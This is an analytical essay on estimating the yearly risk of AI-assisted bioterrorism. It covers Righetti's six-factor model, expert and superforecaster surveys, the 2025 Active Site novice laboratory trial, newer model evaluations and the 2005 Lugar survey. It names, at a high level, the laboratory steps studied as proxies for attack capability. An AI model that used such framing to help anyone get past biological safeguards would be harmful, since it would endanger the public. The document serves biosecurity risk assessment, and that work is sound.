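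The quiet years are more useful as an upper bound on the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the lack of recent attacks provides such a bound for biological weapons, whereas most AI risks have too little data even for that. If the yearly risk had been 6% throughout, the chance of 50 quiet years would have been less than 5%. At a yearly risk of 1% the chance is 61%, and at 0.15% it is 93%. The record is therefore evidence against an estimate of 6%, but it barely helps to decide between 1% and 0.15%.

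It also leaves out attempts that failed early or that the police kept quiet. The public record has about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend such an attack, which is over 30 times the recorded rate.

### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti's own estimate takes the second approach. It covers attacks by one person or an independent group of up to five that start an epidemic and kill more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti runs the model separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The table gives the central values from the report's parameter section, and the last row shows their product.

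| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
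| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.005% |

In the first column, 20% of the 150,000 PhDs, or 30,000 people, have the skill, and 65% of those, or 19,500, could also manage the practical side. At 0.3 attacks per million people a year, they would make 0.00585 attacks a year, or about one every 170 years. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, which gives a 0.117% chance of an epidemic each year.

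The three columns add up to 0.153%, very close to the published 0.15%. The match is partly luck, because the published figures are medians from simulations that vary every input over a range, and rounded inputs don't necessarily reproduce them. The same arithmetic gives 97,500 capable people, compared with 89,000 in the simulation, and a 0.77% yearly chance of an attack of any size, compared with 1% in the report.

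The row about practical obstacles gives a success rate, as the parameter section states, although the report's summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The head count shows that the table label is wrong. If obstacles stopped 65% of the skilled PhDs and only 26% of the other skilled people, about 232,000 people would be capable, more than two and a half times the published number.

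### Where the inputs come from

The numbers of people are the firmest input because they start from American degree statistics. The share with the laboratory skill is much more disputed. In an earlier estimate, 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices 0% to 5%, while a larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Persistence also matters a great deal, and Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required time doubles. The survey answers imply that 63% of the successes among STEM graduates would come from the few willing to keep at it for a year or more. An AI system that helped only those people would not change the total much. To do that, it would have to get novices to succeed within three to six months.

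For the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at how often other difficult plots succeed. Of 32 plots to kill a US president since the Second World War, two (6%) injured or killed the target. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 (78%) succeeded. The closest match comes from a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 48 attempts in it by individuals seeking a biological agent, ten (21%) succeeded, but databases of this kind tend to miss failures.

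The share of people who would try to cause an epidemic is the weakest number in the model. A review of past cases found about two STEM graduates in 30 years who might plausibly have chosen to cause one if they had been able to, which Righetti converts to 0.01 per million people a year. Assassination attempts on American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thought so unreasonable that some of them had probably misread the question. The model uses 0.03 for STEM graduates, between the first two figures. Using 0.1 instead of 0.01 would raise the STEM graduate column tenfold, and it is hard to say what evidence would show which comparison is better.

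The 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the product of three judgements, 40%, 50% and 80%, rounded up from 16%. The report gives fewer reasons for this number than for the others because the details are sensitive, so outsiders can't check it properly.

### What an AI coach adds

The report then supposes that AI has crossed two thresholds. AI crosses the "AI Lab Coach" threshold if, in a randomised trial, access to the best AI raises the share of STEM graduates who complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points. It crosses the "AI Ops Coach" threshold if it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in an earlier study. If AI crosses both thresholds and developers add no safeguards, the report's estimate rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% a year, the same rise that appeared in the earlier calculation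 of AI's share.

With the rounded inputs the total comes to 1.13%, and it is possible to see where the rise comes from by making the changes one at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles to 40%, and others' rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| STEM graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

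The trial would measure only the first of these changes, which triples the risk, and with 100 participants a few lucky or unlucky people could change its result. About two thirds of the increase comes from Righetti's judgements about what else would follow, including the sensible guess that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, which no laboratory study can test. The second threshold has no effect on the arithmetic. Righetti leaves the row for practical obstacles unchanged, assuming that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the extra people who got that far.

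That row also has an unresolved inconsistency. According to the text, Righetti raised the success rate for novices to 50%, but the parameter table lists 26% and the summary table 33%. Using 50% for everyone without a PhD raises the baseline only from 0.15% to 0.19%, but it raises the total with the AI coaches from 1.1% to 2.0%.

### The ranges, and which number to bet on

Righetti gives 90% intervals of 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with the AI coaches, so the two overlap widely. Most of the baseline spread comes from PhDs' willingness to try, which ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million. If the baseline inputs vary independently, willingness accounts for about 60% of the variance on a log scale. Better laboratory trials would not reduce that uncertainty, though intelligence agencies may know more about willingness than they publish.

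Expected deaths are even less certain, because a few enormous epidemics dominate the average. The report estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. It puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year, rising to 14,000 with the AI coaches. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year. The report's figure of 2,000 is lower because it is a median, whereas 2.5 million is close to the average of a skewed distribution whose median is about 1 million.

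The same distinction matters to bettors. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 1.4%. Their probability of an epidemic next year is the average of the two, 0.71%, which is far above the geometric mean of about 0.17%. If Righetti's intervals follow a lognormal distribution, the usual skewed curve for quantities of this kind, the averages are about 0.35% for the baseline and 2.5% with the AI coaches. A bettor who accepted the whole model but sold "yes" contracts at its medians would get less than half of what they were worth.

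The model's event also differs from the one in the redrafted question about 1,000 deaths. The median yearly risk of 1.05% comes to 3.1% over three years, and AI accounts for about 85% of that, or 2.7%. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that AI will have crossed both thresholds for the whole window, and a 60% chance that the panel would recognise a real case. The model's event then adds about 0.5 percentage points to the probability that the panel declares a yes, or 1.1 points if the forecaster starts from the average yearly risk of 2.5%. Larger groups, bombings and false alarms would all raise that probability.

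### The eleven reviewers

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with differing published views and advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on their forecasts. They gave a range for every input, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and could then replace it with a final judgement. Afterwards they read summaries of each other's reasons and could revise their forecasts.

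The reviewers' median for the baseline was 0.1% a year, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. With the AI coaches, it rose to 0.6%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.3%. These figures are slightly lower than Righetti's, partly because the reviewers expected AI to add fewer capable people. The median expert thought the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, whereas Righetti's estimate was 981,000.

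This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own. People tend to anchor on a number they have just seen, and the report acknowledges the trade-off in sharing the draft first. The reviewers also disagreed more than the medians show. Some of their ranges for the same input did not overlap, and they disagreed about the direction of some effects. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, for reasons such as their tending to be better off, while two argued the opposite.

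### The case against multiplying

The best-known criticism of this kind of arithmetic concerned a much bigger model, the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished in 2006. DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review it. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and "models with fidelity far exceeding existing data". It also questioned how the assessment represented terrorists' behaviour. DHS replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments, which left DHS to decide which ones qualified.

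The most fundamental of these objections is that attackers adapt. The committee faulted DHS for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Engineers can multiply failure rates for a reactor because valves don't fail on purpose when the backup pump is off, but attackers look for such weaknesses. Suppose half of the attackers would use one route and half another, with equal chances of success. A model with fixed probabilities predicts that blocking the first route will halve the risk, but if the attackers all switch to the second, the risk stays the same. A safeguard on one company's chatbot could fail in the same way if attackers moved to another model.

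Righetti's model only partly accounts for this. It assumes that attackers become more willing to try as success becomes easier, which is one way a thinking adversary responds. But the size of that response is a guess, and three of the reviewers raised doubts about making any such adjustment. The model also doesn't allow for attackers changing methods. Righetti presents it as an estimate for one narrow route and suggests reading it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI.

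The charge of invented precision is fairer against the 2006 assessment than against a model with six inputs. Righetti keeps the model small so that people can see what they disagree with, publishes the intervals, and offers an interactive version where readers can enter their own values. Still, people tend to repeat a figure like 0.15% without its interval. Similar models can also lead to vastly different conclusions, as Righetti notes happened with two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller.

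Multiplying the success rates of separate steps gives too low a figure when people who pass one step are more likely to pass the other. Suppose 10% of people are very able and pass each of two hurdles 80% of the time, while everyone else always fails both. Then 8% of the whole group pass each hurdle, and multiplying 8% by 8% gives 0.64%. The true share who pass both is 6.4%, ten times as high, because everyone who passes the first hurdle is able and has an 80% chance of passing the second. Righetti warned the reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and raised the success rate for practical obstacles by hand to allow for it. One reviewer did not know how to make such an adjustment because the two steps were too intertwined. Another thought that a good scientist might be terrible at avoiding detection, in which case the correction should be small.

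Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, object to the evidence that goes into such models. They reviewed the available studies and found them "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in method. The trials that compared AI with the internet had found no clear, statistically significant advantage, and none of the studies they knew of connected better access to information with the later stages of an attack. They concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date, since the main trials used GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Their objection about missing connections holds up better, because laboratory trials have only begun to cover one stage, and no trial can test whether people will want to start an epidemic.

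Peppin and colleagues also called for analysis of the whole chain from intention to release, with AI's biological knowledge as only one part. Righetti's model, published a year later, has that structure. It addresses their objection about scope but not the one about evidence, because several of its steps still rely on judgement. It does show which missing evidence matters most.

### Structured elicitation and newer models

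Murray and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, set out a general six-step procedure. Modellers choose a set of scenarios, break each into measurable parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators such as test scores, ask experts how each part would change with those indicators, and combine the answers by simulation. The goal is a statement such as "a model that scores above X on this test will probably cause more than a billion dollars of damage a year", which a regulator could compare with a limit.

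For the expert estimates they use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first gives a private estimate with a range. The group then compares answers and reasons, each expert privately revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the results. The private first round is the main improvement on Righetti's review, because nobody starts from the modeller's number. It can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

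The procedure was developed mostly on cyberattacks, where predictions are easier to check than for epidemics. Attacks are frequent, so flat damage would count against a model that predicts a tenfold rise. But a prediction that the annual chance of an epidemic will rise from 0.15% to 1.0% could be entirely wrong for decades without anyone noticing.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. This is awkward for AI companies in Europe, because the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. One of the two approaches they compare uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how each factor depends on others. A network can represent the able attacker who passes both hurdles, so it handles correlated steps without a manual adjustment.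 But experts may have to answer many more questions. Five yes-or-no factors need five probabilities if they are independent and up to 31 if each can depend on all the others, and experts who struggle to give well-calibrated answers to five questions are unlikely to do better with 31.

Murray and colleagues also explore using language models to make the estimates, since few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. They first compare the models' answers with those of human experts. Agreement shows that a model can reproduce expert judgement, which can save time, but not that the experts are right.

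AI forecasters have done well against real outcomes on other subjects. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places the month before in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. That result doesn't show how well they forecast events as rare as these. A contest can score only questions that resolve before it ends, and almost every question about a one-in-a-hundred event resolves no. Even with 100 independent questions, each with a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% chance that all of them resolve no. A forecaster who had answered 0.15% throughout would then slightly outscore one who had correctly answered 1%. Both AI and human forecasters can show more of their skill on the steps that produce results sooner, such as what the next laboratory trial will find.

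## Two surveys linking AI capabilities to outbreak risk, and how their testable parts turned out

Righetti's model needs several judgements to turn a laboratory result into a yearly risk. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people directly for the final probability, and then how it would change if AI could do certain things. Nobody can yet check a forecast about an epidemic in 2028, but researchers have since tested whether AI can do some of those things.

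The institute has run two surveys linking AI capabilities to outbreak risk. In its capability survey, published in July 2025, it asked how high the risk would be if AI passed various tests. In its trial survey, it asked people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without chatbots. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory.

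### Thirteen abilities and one epidemic

Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters answered the capability survey between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, then considered thirteen scenarios in which tests in the first quarter of 2026 showed that AI had some new ability.

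One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test, the median expert's forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median forecast was 1.25%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported similar results for superforecasters.

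The influenza forecast is oddly the lower of the two. In that scenario half of all amateurs can already make a live virus, whereas a chatbot that answers questions as well as a team of virologists may not be much use to an amateur. With 46 experts, the gap between 1.25% and 1.5% could easily be noise, but one would expect the influenza forecast to be several times higher. An expert could defend the order by arguing that skilled attackers matter most and that expert-level advice mainly helps them. It seems at least as likely that the experts had a rough figure in mind for "AI has become dangerous" and gave it for any alarming scenario. Some of the other abilities raised the forecast by a similar amount.

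The institute also asked how much safeguards would help in the influenza scenario. Respondents were told to assume that frontier models had to be proprietary, that developers had made them resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and that major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Under these assumptions, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% doesn't apply to current conditions, because developers still publish the weights of capable models.

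### A result that forecasters expected after 2030

Most experts thought AI would gain the surveyed abilities between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected the virology result after 2030. By April 2025, two months after the survey closed, the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti writes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The institute thinks AI had probably also met the condition about long-form questions on biological threats.

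The respondents' forecasts proved five years too late within two months, mostly because they did not know what AI could already do, or could very nearly do, when they answered. This is easier to fix than poor foresight, because survey organisers can give current models the test first and tell respondents the scores.

The fivefold rise in their forecasts was at least consistent with their belief that the result was far off, since a condition can raise a forecast that much only if the condition is unlikely.

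### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, so it tested models that their developers have since replaced several times. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could search the web but not use AI.

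Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions. They even had to work out which materials to ask for. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

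| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The individual tasks suggest AI helped a little. The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 80% with AI against 63% without. But that was one comparison among many, and leaving out people who stopped coming weakens the protection against bias that randomisation gives. People with AI also finished that task about six days earlier. When the researchers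 broke the tasks into 22 steps, more people with AI than without completed each step except the last step of assembling DNA.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI increases success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the most likely reading, but no benefit is still possible.

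The trial also provides a rare check on multiplying the success rates of separate steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each, which works only if each later rate is measured among people who passed the earlier tasks. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed all three. Multiplying the overall rates for those two tasks predicts about two such people in each group, but there were four in one group and five in the other. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Righetti's worry that someone who is good at one difficult step is likely to be good at the next.

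### What forecasters expected of the trial

The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median forecasts for success at all three core tasks. The table adds the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

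| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's designers | 19% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts for the group with AI were too high by more than chance can explain. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The forecasts of AI's relative benefit are harder to reject, because a doubling is within the trial's range of uncertainty. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

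The superforecasters came closest, but there is little evidence that they are better at this kind of question. The largest difference between groups was between virologists and everyone else on success with AI, with a *P* value of 0.065. For superforecasters against all the experts, the *P* values were 0.24 with AI and 0.73 without. When the institute repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups stayed in the same order in just over three quarters of the samples. Every group's median was too high in this single trial, so the group with the lowest numbers was bound to come closest.

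The virologists were the least accurate on both success rates, but their expected ratio of 1.3 was the closest to the pooled estimate of 1.4. They seem to have overestimated amateurs much more than they overestimated AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. For a bet on uplift, the virologists' ratio would have been the more useful one, although a ratio of two medians may not match what any single virologist believed.

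### Why the errors went in opposite directions

The virology test and the trial measured different things. On the test, o3 answered questions that experts had written in technical language. In the trial, novices had to notice a problem, describe it, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

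AI can help novices a great deal with tasks that only require an answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet got about 5% of on-screen biology problems right, while novices with AI got over 17%. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The group's share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. However, the two groups scored about the same on a long-form virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. This suggests that AI helps with that kind of task mainly by finding the right information.

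The usual explanation for the gap between performance on a computer and in the lab is tacit knowledge, which was Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reason for doubting that AI makes weapons accessible. The trial supports this explanation only in part. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but over half of the novices without AI managed it. AI also appeared to help most with this task. It did not raise the success rate for assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces on a screen.

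Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why. They found that the models had often given wrong advice about a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials for this task. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made manual skill seem to be the problem. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29).

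The 41% may overstate novices' ability, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Even so, more than half of those who had the right plan failed to carry it out, so practical skill remained an obstacle. The reanalysis came from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. The success with growing cells gives some support to the claim that novices can learn basics quickly. But only nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks, which shows that far fewer succeed when they have to combine several basic skills.

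Forecasters' tendency to overestimate effects probably also contributed. Hong and colleagues point out that people tend to do this when predicting the results of social science experiments. The two surveys also had different respondents and took place at different times. By autumn 2025, it was public knowledge that AI did well on virology tests, and respondents who knew this may have assumed that the skill would carry over to the laboratory.

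Of these explanations, wrong advice matters most for the future. Better chatbots won't help novices much if manual skill was the main obstacle in 2025, but if bad answers caused much of the failure, the trial's result will go out of date as the answers improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

### Why the 1.5% does not measure the effect of AI

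Only part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% comes from the danger added by an AI that can pass the virology test. The experts would also take an early pass as a sign that technology was advancing faster than they had expected, and that companies and governments would have less time to prepare.

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast and a 90% chance that it is slow. She puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.8% if progress is fast and 0.13% if it is slow, so her overall forecast is 0.3%. She expects AI to pass the test by early 2026 in 90% of the fast cases and 2% of the slow ones. If she learns that AI has passed, her probability of fast progress rises to 83%, and her forecast rises to 1.5%.

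These numbers match the survey's, but in this example passing the test has no effect on the risk. If a law made every company train its models to fail the test and changed nothing else, the risk would still be 0.3%. The real effect of expert-level advice is unlikely to be zero, but the survey can't show how much of the rise comes from that advice and how much from everything else an early pass implies.

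The forecast about safeguards has the same weakness, but the error could go the other way. A government might pass a DNA screening law in response to a near miss. The world with the law would then be more dangerous than the world without it for reasons unrelated to screening, so the conditional forecast would understate how much the law helps.

A better survey would hold the pace of progress fixed by having forecasters estimate the risk with and without the ability, first under fast progress and then under slow progress. The forecaster in the example would give 1.8% both times for fast progress and 0.13% both times for slow progress, clearly showing that she didn't think the ability mattered.

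*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later report from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives experts' forecasts from May and June 2026 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. The institute says only that such comparisons "partially identify" the added risk. The forecasts cover both AI systems that act on their own and people who misuse them, so they can't replace a forecast about misuse.

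Random assignment avoids this problem inside the laboratory. The two groups in the Active Site trial differed only by chance and in their access to AI, so a large enough difference in success would have shown the effect of that access. Estimating the risk of an epidemic from the trial's result still requires a conditional forecast, with the same difficulties.

### Whether people revise as they said they would

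Someone who gives 1.5% on the assumption that AI passes a test should give about 1.5% once it has passed. The virology condition came true about a year before the date in the question. Active Site first contacted the institute about its trial in August 2025, so the trial survey shows what a similar group thought after the condition was met. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, and about three quarters of respondents gave 1% or less. The event was defined slightly more broadly than before, since an outbreak with $1 trillion in damage also counted.

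This suggests, but falls well short of proving, that people don't revise their forecasts as they said they would. The two samples were different, and the later one had a larger share of superforecasters. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's result. Others had good reasons to set aside their earlier reasoning, because a conditional forecast tells people what to believe only if they learn that the condition is true and nothing else that matters. By late 2025, they could also see that AI companies had strengthened their safeguards, and they might have concluded that the test was easier than it had looked. An expert who reasons like this can justifiably stay at 0.3%, but then her conditional forecast of 1.5% was a poor guide to what she would think once the condition was met. To find out who followed their conditional forecasts, the institute would have to survey the original 68 people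 again.

Betting money on a conditional forecast makes the forecast harder to abandon later. Two people could trade a contract at 1.5 cents that pays a dollar if the epidemic happens in 2028, and agree to cancel the trade unless AI passes the test by March 2026. If AI passes and the buyer decides in April that the chance is only 0.3%, the contract is, by the buyer's own estimate, worth a fifth of its price.

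The trial survey did have a follow-up with the same people. Three months after the original, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Leaving the forecast unchanged makes sense for someone who thinks amateurs were never the main danger, especially as the forecast also covers outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents.

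The fall in the median is small compared with the disagreement between respondents. In the original survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower the second time, but respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, and some may have moved towards the group just to conform.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine that Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts in the capability survey gave for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza. The medians rise almost linearly with the success rate, as if about a third of the original risk grew in proportion to novices'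 success and the rest stayed the same.

Before the real results came out, though, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, and still put the risk at 0.3%. When an imaginary trial produced nearly the same success rate, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. The two medians needn't come from the same people, and there is also a sensible reason for the difference. A jump from 5% in 2025 to 25% in 2026 would mean that AI was improving very quickly, which would also justify a higher risk estimate for 2028.

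### Evidence from 2026 models

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviewed the field in September and still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. The evidence on newer models comes almost entirely from tasks done on a computer. The review reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on several digital tasks, including some in laboratory automation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's latest flagship highly capable on biology tests, but not distinctly better than earlier models. The written tests whose results surprised forecasters in 2025 now do little to distinguish each new model from the one before it.

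AI agents have more room to improve on harder tasks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. This is a company's own benchmark and covers drug discovery and genomics, but a novice working alone would also most need help choosing the next experiment after a failure. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar result from a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which scientists reported using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory.

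The closest thing to a new uplift trial is a written exercise by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan attacks, some with a pre-release model and others with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers confirmed a material improvement from the model only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. Participants didn't have to carry out any step of their plans, so the result can't show whether a lack of practical skill would have stopped them.

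A repeat of the laboratory trial would be more informative, and Active Site says it is committed to running one. Righetti wants such trials every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Respondents in the trial survey have already forecast the results of a repeat. Their median forecast was that 7% of participants with AI would succeed at all three core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77.

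That is a confident prediction of almost no change, but the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose 2026 models led all 60 people who requested materials to the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and 41% of them then succeeded, as in 2025. About 25 people would complete the DNA task instead of 12. If success at all three core tasks rose in proportion, it would reach 11% in 2026, four years ahead of the forecast. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the people whom AI misled would have done the lab work as well as the others.

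A trial of the same size could not reliably distinguish 7% (five people) from 11% (eight or nine). A bet on whether bad advice or lack of practice held the novices back would therefore be better based on the DNA task alone, where, by the same reasoning, the expected success rate is 32% instead of 16%.

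## How earlier predictions of attacks turned out

For more than twenty years, people have published forecasts of whether mass-casualty attacks would happen by a given date, and many of those dates have passed. The nuclear and biological disasters they warned of have not happened. How wrong the forecasters were depends on the probabilities they gave, which ranged from zero to 100%, and on exactly what they predicted.

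### Lugar's experts, 2005

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005. Eighty-five replied, including a former director of the CIA and two former defence secretaries. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains their answers but doesn't identify who gave each one.

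He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world within five years and within ten. The biological questions were about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the chemical ones used almost the same words. The radiological questions were about a dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material) that "affects a major portion of a city". The median answers for five years were 10% for a nuclear attack, 10% for a biological one, 15% for a chemical one and 25% for a dirty bomb. For ten years they were 20%, 20%, 15% and 40%, in the same order. Most of the averages were higher than the medians because some respondents were close to certain that an attack would happen. Four people put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%.

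The survey's best-known figure is a 50% chance of some attack with these weapons within five years, but Lugar didn't ask respondents to estimate it. He warned that the four risks were not independent and so could not simply be compounded, then wrote that the answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. Compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives very similar figures. It implies a 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 52% chance of no attack in five years, and so a 48% chance of at least one, rising to 67% over ten years. If the same conditions make all four kinds of attack more likely, the combined risk is lower, and it could be as low as the 25% for a dirty bomb alone.

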